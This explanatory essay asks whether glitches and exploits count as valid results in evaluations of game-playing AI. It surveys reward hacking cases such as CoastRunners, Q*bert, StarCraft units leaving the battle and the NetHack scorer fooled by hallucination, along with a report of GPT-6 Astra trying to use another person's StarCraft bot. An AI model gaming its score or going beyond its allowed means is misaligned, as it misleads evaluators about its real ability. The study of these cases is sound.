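# Whether exploits and physics glitches count as valid solutions in evaluations of game-playing AI

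## What is a glitch, and what does an evaluation of a game-playing agent measure?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long tested their programs on games. They build an agent, the program that chooses the moves, and connect it to an environment, which consists of the game and the software that presents it to the agent and returns a score. Sometimes an agent succeeds in a way nobody planned for. It passes through a wall, collects the same few points for hours, or presses buttons with timing no person could match. Somebody then has to decide whether the success counts. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about this, partly because "does it count?" combines several questions with separate answers.

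### How a game test works

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 stories about AI systems that surprised their builders, gives the usual reasons for testing on games. Games take little compute to simulate and often run faster than real time, and their makers have spent years tuning them to draw complex skills out of human players.

The test runs as a loop in which the environment sends the agent an observation, which may be a screenshot or a text description, and the agent sends back an input, such as a button press. The game then moves forward a step, and the loop repeats until the agent reaches an end state or runs out of time. A language model also needs a harness, meaning the tools, memory and interface that let it play.

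*SPEEDRUNBENCH*, by Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, a benchmark of how quickly language models can finish games, formalizes this. A game has a set of states S, a finite set of actions A (the inputs that the console's controller allows) and a fixed starting state s₀, just after power-on. Each action advances the game by one frame, which lasts about 17 milliseconds at 60 frames a second. The game is deterministic, so a list of actions a₁, …, aₙ determines a run. The score is the frame number at which the run reaches the goal, and lower is better.

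Under this definition, any list of inputs that ends in the goal state is a run, regardless of walls or the route the designer intended. If the program lets a character slip through a locked door, a run that goes through the door is as good as one that fetches the key. To exclude that run, someone has to change the goal, change the game, ban certain tricks, or watch the recording.

People use evaluation scores to make claims about a model's abilities. In *Pokémon Blue*, Fujinuma and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 reached the first gym badge in 160,021 frames (about 44 minutes) and Grok 4.6 in 477,140, against a human record of roughly 40,435. The claim drawn from these measurements is that low frame counts reflect exploration, discovery and the ability to hold a long plan together, and that these abilities may carry over to long programming tasks. Construct validity is the degree to which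 a score measures the ability that people read into it. A score can lack it even without any trickery. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 406 hours to finish *Pokémon Blue*, and GPT-5 finished a Pokémon game in 6,470 steps, but the runs used different harnesses and different ways of counting, so the two figures don't show which model plays better.

### Glitches, exploits and sequence breaks

A glitch is behaviour that a game's makers did not intend, caused by an error or gap in its program. The best catalogue of glitches comes from speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) sorts 237 known glitches from four early Super Mario games by the programming weakness behind each. About 45% involved time and state, such as the game doing things in the wrong order or failing to clear a setting that no longer applied.

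The "wall jump" in *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) is a typical glitch. On every frame, the game moves Mario according to his speed, then checks for collisions and corrects his position if he has ended up somewhere impossible. So when he runs into a wall, he goes slightly into it. The code for jumping checks for a block immediately below him, and the wall's bricks count as blocks. If the player presses the jump button before the game corrects his position, Mario gets an extra jump off the side of the wall.

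The definition depends on what a game's makers intended, which can be hard to establish. Forward and colleagues worked from what the games do on screen, without source code, and they concede that they cannot know whether the makers meant some of the behaviour. One of their categories is "correct but surprising". The intent behind most of the famous glitches is not seriously in doubt (Nintendo did not mean players to skip the whole of *Super Mario World*), but for others the label "glitch" is a guess about what programmers were thinking decades ago.

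An exploit is the deliberate or learned use of a glitch or loophole to gain an advantage. The loophole need not involve an error. In *Super Smash Bros. Melee*, a fighter who dodges diagonally into the ground keeps the momentum of the dodge and slides, which lets a skilled player attack while moving. The program works as written, but its makers had not planned this use. Calling a play an exploit also does not settle whether it is legitimate. *Investigating the Prominence and Severity of Bugs and Glitches Within Games* (2025) describes a dispute about this in professional *Counter-Strike*, a team shooting game. Some people count any advantage from a bug as cheating, while others reply that they use what is in the game and alter nothing. Some tournaments ban particular bugs in writing. Others rely on a gentleman's agreement, and the organisers may have no penalty to apply when a team breaks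 it.

A sequence break means reaching a later part of a game without doing what its designers meant the player to do first. The term dates from 2003, when a player of *Metroid Prime* collected two items without fighting the monster meant to block the way. Some sequence breaks depend on a glitch, while others need only an unusually skillful jump.

### Seven kinds of unexpected play

The kinds below are listed roughly from least to most disputed. The order is a judgement, and a single run can belong to more than one kind.

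1. A surprising but ordinary strategy: AlphaGo's Move 37, a legal move in the board game Go that most professionals would not have considered.
2. Farming points: in a 2021 contest on *NetHack*, a dungeon game, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points, Dharna and colleagues report, and did not progress towards the amulet that a player must fetch to win.
3. A sequence break: in *Super Mario 64*, a player can pick up a rabbit, stand with Mario's back to a locked door and put the rabbit down, at which point the game nudges Mario backwards through the door.
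4. An engine or physics bug: the wall jump, or the simulated hide-and-seek players that learned to "surf" on top of boxes.
5. Corrupting the game's memory through normal inputs: the speedrunner SethBling finished *Super Mario World* in 45 seconds by jumping and throwing shells on the first level until the game's memory held an instruction to play the closing credits.
6. Inputs no human could make: in a tool-assisted speedrun, software replays a prepared list of inputs with more than human precision, and one such run turned *Super Mario World* into a version of *Super Mario Maker* in front of an audience.
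7. Acting on files or software outside the game: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to get ahead in *StarCraft* by taking a bot that a human had written, according to Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*.

Superhuman input differs from the other kinds because it needs no bug or loophole. A run with timing no human could match may consist entirely of moves the designers wanted to see. People object to the player's abilities, whereas with the other kinds they usually object to the move itself or to what somebody concludes from it.

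### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo had learned from games between strong human players, then improved by playing against versions of itself. One of its neural networks proposed moves and another estimated who would win.

On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn to play it on the third or fourth line. In an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver of DeepMind, who was in Seoul, recalled that some players suspected the person placing AlphaGo's stones of a mistake. Marc Lanctot, another DeepMind researcher, was watching in London, where a colleague who knew the game well stopped short while explaining the moves. The room spent the next hour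 or two trying to understand the move. Google estimated after the match that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing it. AlphaGo won that game and took the match 4–1.

Silver said that Move 37 "broke every rule that Go players are taught", but these were rules of thumb. The actual rules of Go allowed the move, and would have allowed Lee to play it too. Lee also treated it as legitimate play, and DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative". Two games later, Lee won game four with move 78, to which Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 odds. Move 37 was surprising because it went against custom, and that custom changed as professionals studied the program's openings and played them in top-level competition.

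### The CoastRunners boat

The other case, from the end of the same year, is *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that runs on a web page. The game awards points for hitting targets laid out along the course rather than for progress along it, although most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the company's researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced and put the game into an internal benchmark for racing.

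They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and repeats those that raise its reward, here the game score. The agent found a lagoon off the course where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, and it never finished the race. But it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than anyone can score by completing the course in the normal way.

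This story involves no glitch. The targets reappeared as usual and the score went up by the proper amount, but the researchers were wrong to assume that earning points would mean racing. Accounts differ slightly over where the points came from. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the reward for hitting targets as a "shaping reward", an extra that researchers add to help an agent learn. In OpenAI's first-hand account, the points are the game's own. In that account, the boat did very well at *CoastRunners* by the game's own scoring, and plenty of people play games for the high score. It still failed at racing, which is what the benchmark was for.

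Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and this sort of loophole on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions. At one end, researchers have specified the task correctly and welcome the agent's ingenuity. At the other, they have specified it badly and the same ingenuity produces nonsense. Krakovna and colleagues write that there is no objective way to tell the two apart. That seems too pessimistic about the ends of the spectrum, where the difference is easy to see: winning is the point of a Go match, whereas points in *CoastRunners* were a proxy for another goal. The claim holds better for the middle, where the only way to know whether the specification was right is to ask what the designers wanted, and they may never have thought about it.

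### A flawed score or a flawed environment

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that satisfies the scoring rule but not the task its designers meant. Dharna and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In the first, the agent uses the game's mechanics as intended, but the score rewards the wrong thing, so the remedy is to change what earns reward. In the second, the score is reasonable, but the environment contains a bug or lacks a constraint that everyone took for granted, so the remedy is to repair the environment.

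The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which small teams of agents fight battles in *StarCraft II*, provides examples of both a flawed score and a flawed environment. The score rewarded damage to the enemy, including damage to the energy shields that some units carry. Those shields recharge, so the agents learned to leave enemies alive, wait for the shields to come back and hit them again. The environment was flawed because the test software controlled the agents only within a certain area. In other early experiments, the agents learned to run out of that area, at which point *StarCraft II*'s built-in computer player took over and fought the battle rather competently. Rewards rose, and the researchers thought that the agents were learning to fight.

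This classification depends on how the researchers fixed the problem. They changed the boundary so that the built-in player no longer stepped in. Dharna and colleagues write that if they had left the boundary alone and docked points for crossing it, they would have classed the same behaviour as a flawed score. The hide-and-seek researchers used both kinds of fix when their hiders started running away for ever. They walled in the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. Dharna and colleagues class *CoastRunners* as a flawed score, but even that problem would probably not have arisen on a course without a lagoon.

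They call the boundary between a flaw in the scoring rule and a flaw in the environment fuzzy because the scoring rule and the environment's constraints jointly define the task. A designer who wants to stop a certain list of inputs from winning can change the score for the end state they reach, or change the game so that they no longer reach it. The distinction is a good guide for someone repairing a benchmark, but it is much less useful to someone deciding whether to believe an existing result, since the label depends on a later repair.

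### Three questions about a result

The game and its rules determine whether a move is within the game. AlphaGo's move 37 was within the game of Go, and circling the lagoon was within *CoastRunners*. GPT-6 Astra's attempt to use someone else's bot was not a move in *StarCraft*.

Whether the comparison with humans is fair depends on the two players and the conditions they played under. Someone might object that AlphaGo ran on more than a thousand processors, but Lee could have played Move 37 himself. The 20% margin in *CoastRunners* is a more doubtful comparison, because the human players may have been trying to win the race while the program pursued a different goal.

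A score can support some claims about an agent but not others. Beating Lee is evidence that AlphaGo played Go better than one of the best players alive. Google also wrote that the match boded well for using AI on other problems, but a Go result is only suggestive of that. The boat's score supports a claim about collecting points, but not one about racing.

The answers can differ within a single test. In one setting of their benchmark, Fujinuma and colleagues let the agent write a complete list of inputs, replay it, read off the finishing frame and edit the list, for up to 200 rounds. The controller allows every input, so the run is within the game. But a human playing in real time can't revise a run frame by frame, so the agent and the human don't compete on equal terms. The finishing frame is still fair evidence that the agent can improve a route by repeated trial.

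## Which glitches have trained agents used, and what did researchers do about them?

The best-documented cases date from 2017 to 2022. Researchers trained these agents by trial and error or by search, often over millions of games, without telling them about any bugs. When an agent happened upon a bug that raised its score, training made that behaviour more common. Some researchers kept the resulting score, while others patched the game or threw out the affected runs. Several teams did not treat all the bugs in a game the same way.

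### Q\*bert's blinking platforms

Several of the cases come from the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of old Atari games that run on an emulator, which is a program that imitates the original console. One of the games is *Q\*bert*, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and finishes a level by changing the colour of every cube.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tried an evolution strategy, a simple search method from the 1970s, on *Q\*bert* and seven other Atari games. Their agent was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. In each round, the program made 798 copies of the network, added random noise to each copy and let it play one game. It then shifted the original network towards the 50 copies that had scored best:

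θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + σ(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

Here θₜ stands for the network's parameters in round t, εⱼ for the noise in the j-th best copy, σ for the size of the noise, and wⱼ for a weight that is larger for higher-scoring copies. The formula uses only the ranking of the scores, so a copy that scores through a bug affects the update as much as one that reaches the same rank by playing well.

In one of three long training runs, the agent finished the first level and then hopped from platform to platform in no obvious pattern. The game did not move on to the second round, but the platforms began to blink and the score rose quickly, reaching nearly 1 million points by the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that they did not know why this happened.

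The trick was unreliable. They tested the finished network in 30 games that differed only in a short random wait at the start. Eight games scored nearly a million, and the other 22 ended with a low score. Those eight account for almost all of the reported average of 263,242 (standard deviation 433,050), so probably no single game ended near that average. The other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137, and the best run of the rival algorithm averaged 12,775.

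Chrabaszcz and colleagues kept the figure in the table with the ordinary ones, described the bug in the text, and listed its discovery among the paper's contributions. Including the figure had little effect on their main comparison of the two algorithms, because they used a Mann–Whitney test. This test uses only the order of the scores, so a game won by a million points counted no more than one won by ten. The simple method did significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons and worse in 7. The bug also fit their argument that evolution strategies find different solutions from reinforcement learning.

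Another of their *Q\*bert* agents earned extra lives without using a bug. It waited until an enemy was right next to it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died, which earned the agent enough points for an extra life, and the agent repeated the trick. This is closer to what the *CoastRunners* boat did than to a glitch. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes a similar loophole in *Road Runner*, another Atari game. An agent that dies at a precise moment repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the harder second level. The researchers on that project tried to prevent these deaths during training with a "Blocker", a second neural network meant to stop fatal moves. They warned that the agent might still find ways of dying that looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training examples.

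### Sonic goes through the wall

In April 2018, OpenAI launched a contest on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games to test whether an agent could use what it had learned on some levels to play others. One of OpenAI's own agents, trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, found it could slip through a level's walls and keep moving right. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) gives this as an example of the odd behaviour that particular reward functions can produce.

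The reward explains why going through a wall paid. Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, set it at 9,000 points for reaching the end of a level, handed out in proportion to the horizontal distance covered, plus up to 1,000 for finishing quickly. But many levels require the player to double back. In part of one level, an average player spends 20 to 30 seconds on a detour before getting any further right than before. Nichol and colleagues adjusted the reward so that their own agents lost nothing by going back, but the agents still earned nothing until they passed their previous furthest point. An agent that goes through the wall can skip such a detour. (Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* places the glitch in the game's water zones. It also describes a reward for collecting rings and beating enemies, which does not match the reward that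 Nichol and colleagues describe.)

OpenAI did not mention a patch or give a figure for how much the agent gained. The benchmark counts a level as complete once the player passes a certain horizontal position, so a run through the wall would count in full.

For the final ranking, OpenAI tested the ten leading entries on 11 new levels. The best scored 4,692 out of 10,000. The winners had used general learning methods, which OpenAI took as a sign that "one can't cheat through this problem". By cheating, it meant tailoring an entry to the contest. The winning agents may still have gone through walls, but the scores show that any glitches they found didn't take them very far.

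### Montezuma's Revenge

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores chambers, collecting keys and jewels and avoiding traps. An agent that presses buttons at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps, so researchers have used the game to test exploration. Two teams that did well at the game encountered a total of four oddities.

In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) trained an agent using a recording of one human game, which reached 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. They had made the recording with a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The agent first practiced from a point just before the end of the recording. Each time at least 20% of its attempts matched the human score from the current starting point, the program moved that point back a little, until the agent was playing the whole game. After two weeks of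 training on 128 graphics processors, the agent scored 74,500, against a previous published best of 41,098.

Almost nine minutes into the agent's roughly 12-minute game, a key reappeared, which let the agent take a different route from the one in the recording. In their paper, Salimans and Chen call this "a feature of the game that was unknown to us" and explain that enough time had passed for the key to come back. The notes to the code, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, attribute the reappearance to "a flaw in the emulator". OpenAI released the code when it announced the result in July 2018, and the paper followed in December, so the researchers may have changed their minds.

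If the key reappears after a while on the original cartridge, any player could take advantage of it, and it may not be a glitch. If it reappears only in the emulator, the agent was playing a slightly different game from the console version. Salimans and Chen kept the score. The key may not have added much to it, since they attributed the agent's lead over the recording to extra diamonds.

The second team, Ecoffet and colleagues, used a method called Go-Explore. It keeps an archive of the places an agent has reached, returns to one of them, explores at random from there, and adds any new places to the archive. It then trains a network to repeat the best run reliably, using Salimans and Chen's procedure. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that in *Montezuma's Revenge* the search found a little-known bug called the "treasure room curse". The treasure room is the last room of a level, and the game normally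 moves the player on after a certain time, but a specific sequence of actions prevents this. Gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing, so the score can climb for as long as the agent stays.

Ecoffet and colleagues removed every run that had triggered the curse before they chose the best runs for training, so that the bug would not inflate their scores. This was strict, because the curse seems to be part of the game itself, so a human player could use it too.

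Two other bugs worked against the agent. *First return, then explore* (2020), a later paper on the same method, explains that the score counter in *Montezuma's Revenge* rolls over after 1 million, which the Arcade Learning Environment treats as a loss of 1 million points. After the team patched this, Go-Explore could learn to beat the human world record of 1.2 million by a wide margin. No earlier agent had scored high enough for the problem to arise.

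*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that agents had already run into the same fault in other games, including *Asterix*, *Video Pinball* and *Defender*. One agent played *Asterix* almost perfectly, but its recorded score could be anywhere from 0 to 1 million, depending on where the counter stood when the game ended. A weaker agent could therefore score higher in a published comparison, even if neither agent had exploited anything.

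The other bug that hurt Go-Explore stops a player on the last life from moving up to the next level, which doesn't happen in the original game. Losing a life carries no penalty and can be a quick way past a hazard or back to the entrance of a room. One version of the agent lost lives so often that it frequently reached the treasure room on its last life and got stuck there. For that version, the team ended each attempt at the first death. This avoided the bug but made the game harder, because the agent could no longer use dying as a shortcut.

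### Box surfing and vanishing ramps

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, built their own version of hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes and ramps that the agents could grab, move and lock in place. At each step, hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers' reward was the reverse. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare. Both teams learned by reinforcement learning, playing against each other, so a new strategy on one side pushed the other to find a way to counter it.

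After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders soon began dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games in all, the seekers started bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp onto the box, and riding it to the hiders' fort.

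Box surfing works because the researchers let agents move by applying a force to themselves, even when they aren't touching the floor. If an agent grabs the box underneath it while moving, the box moves too. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because there is nothing to push against. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their fort.

Baker and colleagues counted box surfing as the fifth of six stages of strategy and the defence against it as the sixth. But they also included box surfing among the "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" that agents had exploited, and they hoped that later work would find ways to build environments without such behaviour.

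Box surfing is fair evidence for Baker and colleagues' claim that competition keeps producing new strategies, since the hiders had to find a response. It is much weaker evidence for their claim that the agents learn physical skills of the kind people use. Baker and colleagues also took agents from each of the six stages and trained them on new tasks. On tasks that involved moving and placing objects, an agent's performance depended little on the stage it came from.

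The hiders also found a simpler glitch. Dharna and colleagues recount that if the hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Here the fault lay in the physics engine, which is supposed to stop solid objects from passing through each other. Packt Hub, a technology site, reports that the seekers could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, presented such tricks as surprising behaviours and said that agents quite often exploit an environment in ways its builders did not intend.

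The researchers also tried to stop hiders from running away endlessly. They walled in the arena and set a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square, in a game where agents otherwise gained or lost one point at a time. They do not say why they acted against running away but not box surfing. A likely reason is that running away ended the contest between the two teams, while box surfing gave the hiders a new problem to solve.

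### StarCraft units that left the battle

Running away also worked in early tests of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, where *StarCraft II*'s built-in computer player took over any team that left the permitted area. Each test is a small battle between two armies (Samvelyan et al., *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, 2019). A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's own program is supposed to control the other. The score is the share of battles won, and a battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat.

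Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the team noticed the problem only when it watched the agents play. Walking out was much easier for the agents to learn than winning as intended, which required precise control of each unit and coordinated attacks.

This case is less debatable than *Q\*bert*. The *Q\*bert* agent made every hop that scored, however strange the result, whereas the *StarCraft* agents stopped playing once they had crossed the line. Any battle won after that is almost no evidence about the agents, though it is some evidence about the company's built-in player.

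*SMAClite* (2023), a lighter remake of the benchmark, reports a test of the enemy army, which the game's built-in player supposedly controlled at the "very difficult" setting. SMAClite's developers found the enemy's behaviour suspiciously simple, so on three maps they changed only the difficulty setting, then removed the computer opponent altogether. Neither the enemy units' behaviour nor the rewards changed. The developers concluded that the built-in player never gave those units any orders. Each map contained one fixed instruction, to advance on a certain point and attack. If the developers are right, agents that seemed to beat a "very difficult" opponent had beaten an army following a single command, and the score could mislead without any agent exploiting anything.

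### Minecraft items that were not there

The *Minecraft* agent in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) had an advantage over the others because it had learned from recordings of people playing. OpenAI researchers first recorded a small set of games along with the players' key presses and mouse movements. They used these recordings to train a model to work out which action had led from one video frame to the next, then used the model to label a huge number of *Minecraft* videos from the internet. They trained the agent to imitate the players in those videos, then trained it further by reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe, with a reward for each item needed along the way. A reinforcement learning run took about six days and 1.4 million games.

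Rewarding an agent for each item can teach it the wrong behavior even when the game works properly. For instance, the quickest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready, but this leaves behind the crafting table that the agent needs to make its next tool, a stone pickaxe.

Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch in *Minecraft*'s recipe book, which fills a grid with an item's ingredients when the player clicks on that item. If the player closes the inventory before the grid has filled, the item can appear in the inventory even though the player never made it. The player can't use the item, and the game doesn't record any crafting, but the reward function counted the item as obtained. An agent could therefore collect the reward for a crafting table without having the table it needed to make even a wooden pickaxe.

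In this case the exploit held the agent back. The researchers suspected that false crafting was the main reason reinforcement learning failed when they started from the general model. The problem did not appear when they started from a version with extra training on the first few minutes of human games, in which people nearly always make a crafting table and simple tools. That agent already knew how to craft properly and could go on to items worth more. Falsely crafting a table would have earned it a quick reward but blocked the larger ones that come later. The researchers could presumably also have rewarded recorded crafting events, which the glitch did not produce.

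Another agent exploited its scorer in much the same way in the dungeon game *NetHack*. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and it appeared to succeed 40% of the time, far more often than earlier agents. When the researchers watched its games, they found that it had stayed on the first level, killed a yellow mold and eaten it. Eating the mold causes hallucinations, which make the game keep changing how every monster looks. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the test software recorded a success. Earlier agents had never found this exploit. The researchers thought that theirs explored more thoroughly because a language model had helped to set its rewards.

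### How the treatments compare

| Case | Kind of unexpected play | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| *Q\*bert*: blinking platforms | Engine bug, cause unknown | Kept the score and described the bug |
| *Q\*bert*: luring an enemy off the edge | Farming points | Described it as an interesting solution |
| *Road Runner*: dying to replay level 1 | Farming points | Tried to block the deaths during training |
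| *Sonic*: passing through walls | Physics bug | Showed it as odd behaviour, with no patch mentioned |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*: reappearing key | Game feature or emulator flaw | Kept the score |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*: treasure room curse | Engine bug | Filtered out the affected runs |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*: score rollover | Bug that cost the agent points | Patched the environment |
| *Montezuma's Revenge*: stuck on the last life | Bug that blocked the agent | Ended each attempt at the first death |
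| Hide-and-seek: box surfing | Physics loophole | Counted it as one of six stages |
| Hide-and-seek: removing ramps | Physics bug | Reported it as a surprising behaviour |
| Hide-and-seek: running away | Missing boundary | Added walls and a penalty |
| *StarCraft II*: leaving the battle | Gap in the test software | Changed the boundary |
| *Minecraft*: false crafting | Engine bug that fooled the reward | Reported the failure; another starting model avoided it |

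The purpose of the research explains these decisions better than the kind of bug does. An engine bug produced endless points in both *Q\*bert* and the treasure room, but one team published the score and the other filtered it out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues were studying how evolution strategies search, and Baker and colleagues wanted to see one strategy provoke another, so an exploit could count as a finding for both. An exploit spoiled the measurement for the Go-Explore team, which compared its scores with human records, and for the *StarCraft* researchers, who wanted agents that could fight.

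This pattern holds only loosely, however, because Salimans and Chen also compared their score with those of earlier agents, yet they kept the reappearing key. The difference may partly be due to how many points each bug gave, since the key may have added few while the treasure room offered unlimited points. Whether the researchers understood the bug probably mattered too. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could have dropped their *Q\*bert* score, but they could hardly have patched a bug they couldn't explain.

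The published cases are a skewed sample, because a team that finds a bug early and fixes it has little reason to write about it. Foerster's account of the *StarCraft* handover appeared in a collection of such stories in 2026, seven years after the benchmark came out.

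## Is everything the program allows part of the game's rules?

The *Q\*bert* agent that scored nearly a million points from blinking platforms only moved an emulated joystick. It altered no files, and nobody had told it not to exploit the glitch. One could argue that its score is valid because it followed the only rules it had, which were the game's program. If this argument holds, it applies to nearly every glitch that trained agents have found.

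### The program as a rulebook

A chess player can physically move a bishop like a rook even though the rules forbid it, so somebody has to notice and object. In a video game, the program determines the result of each input without a referee. Beatty (2012), in *The Rules of the Game*, sums up the idea as "There are no house rules for Halo", but qualifies it with "That's the idea, at least".

Let A again be the controller's inputs, and let L(s) be the set of legal moves when the game is in state s. In chess, L(s) changes with every position and is far smaller than the set of ways a player could physically move the pieces. A video game's program accepts every input in every state and returns a next state, even if some inputs do nothing. So L(s) = A for every s, and no sequence of inputs can contain an illegal move.

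The full argument runs as follows:

1. A game's rules settle which moves players may make and what follows from each move.
2. In a video game, the program settles both.
3. So the program is the game's rules, unless somebody has added written ones.
4. The agent used only the controller's inputs, and no written rule forbade the result.
5. So the agent broke no rule, and its result is legal play.

Treating everything the program allows as part of the rules has real advantages. The program is the same for every player, and nobody has to guess what a programmer intended in 1982. This approach also gives fair notice to agents that learn by trial and error, which can discover the rules only from what the program does. Step 4 still excludes some things, such as GPT-6 Astra's attempt to use somebody else's *StarCraft* bot.

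The weak point is step 3. *On Digital Cheating* (2016) starts from much the same facts but concludes that video games contain no rules at all. Players are limited by "what is possible, not what is allowed". Rules exist only around the game, for example about whether you may look at your opponent's half of the screen. On this view, a program is more like gravity than like a rulebook. A high jumper can't break the law of gravity, but a jump from a trampoline still isn't legal. Leino, who starts from the experience of being stuck in a loop of deaths in *Fallout: New Vegas*, also doubts that single-player computer games are games in the traditional sense. He compares them to pinball machines and calls them "playable artifacts".

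If the program is like gravity, no agent can break its rules, so the fact that an agent broke none doesn't separate valid runs from invalid ones. It is also unclear whether "the program" means only the original game or includes the emulator and test software that an evaluation usually adds. The *StarCraft* agents that walked off the battlefield won because of a gap in the test software, and they too used only permitted inputs. Few people would call those wins legal play, so anyone making this argument would also have to say which rules make up the game.

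### Formalism: only the rules count

Formalists hold that a game is its written rules and nothing more. Their central text is *The Grasshopper* (1978) by the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) sets out the four parts of his account:

- a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a golf ball into a hole
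- permitted means, which are less efficient than the alternatives (a golfer may not drop the ball in by hand)
- rules that impose those limits
- the "lusory attitude", in which players accept the rules because doing so makes the game possible.

In *Q\*bert*, the goal could be a high score, and the permitted means would be the joystick. Changing the score directly in the console's memory would be more efficient but not permitted. The agent used the joystick, so a formalist who takes the program as the rules has to accept its score. A formalist who takes the printed instructions as the rules could reject the score only if those instructions prohibit hopping on blinking platforms.

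The lusory attitude is a problem for anyone who wants to use Suits to defend the agent. The *Q\*bert* network did not accept any rules for the sake of having a game, so on a strict reading of Suits's definition, it wasn't playing a game in that run or any other. The Encyclopedia counts computers among the players of games like chess, so perhaps the condition can be loosened. One could say the researchers have the attitude on the agent's behalf when they restrict it to the joystick.

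A more serious objection is that written rules can't cover every case or fully specify how they should be applied. When a player does something the rule-makers never considered, a formalist can say only that they didn't forbid it. *Formalism Conventionalized* answers this objection by adding the philosopher David Lewis's account of conventions, which are shared habits that let people coordinate, like driving on the same side of the road. On this view, conventions determine which rules a group is using and adapt them, and Suits's definition then applies to those rules.

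R. Scott Kretchmar, another philosopher of sport, replies that people create rules to set themselves problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless, so formalists have a standard for judging rules. By that standard, a version of *Q\*bert* that awards nearly a million points for aimless-looking hopping is a badly made game. But its rules are still the rules of the game, so Kretchmar's reply gives a reason to change them and not much of a reason to strike out a score that an agent earned before the change.

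### Conventions: unwritten rules bind too

In "The Ethos of Games" (1981), Fred D'Agostino argued that a game also includes its "ethos", the unofficial conventions that determine how players apply the rules. For example, soccer players kick the ball out of play when somebody is hurt. No written rule requires this, but other players blame anyone who carries on. Conventions vary between groups, and casual players often ignore the offside rule.

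For a conventionalist, the verdict on *Q\*bert* depends on whose conventions apply. A club that keeps records of human Atari scores might well reject a score earned through the blinking-platforms bug. AI researchers had no settled practice at the time. One team published its *Q\*bert* score, while another discarded its treasure-room runs. It is therefore hard to fault the researchers who kept the score, especially since they described the bug openly.

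Critics object that conventionalists mistake what people do for what they should do. If every laboratory published its scores without watching the games, that convention would still be a bad one. William J. Morgan replies by distinguishing surface conventions, which help players coordinate, from deep ones, which reflect what they think the activity is for. The amateur ideal of playing for love of the game is a deep convention, and people can use it to criticise surface conventions. In AI research, the deep convention might be that readers should be able to learn something about the agent from its score, and publishing scores without watching the games would violate it.

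But the Encyclopedia leaves open what then justifies the deep conventions. This is probably a bigger problem for philosophers of sport than for someone running a test, who can at least say why they are running it.

### Interpretivism: what is the game for?

Interpretivists such as J. S. Russell and Robert Simon think players and officials should read the rules in light of the game's purpose. Russell's main example is a baseball game between Louisville and Brooklyn in 1887. Louisville's Reddy Mack had just scored when he got in the way of Brooklyn's catcher, which let a teammate score as well. The rules barred only base runners from interfering with fielders, and Mack had stopped being a runner when he crossed home plate.

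The umpire called the teammate out anyway. If he had followed the text, players who had already scored could have held down the catcher, and baseball would have become partly a wrestling contest. The league later changed its rules to match his ruling. Russell concludes that officials should interpret rules to protect the skills a game is meant to draw out.

The agent got points from the blinking platforms in *Q\*bert* without having to plan a route or avoid enemies, so an interpretivist would probably disregard those points.

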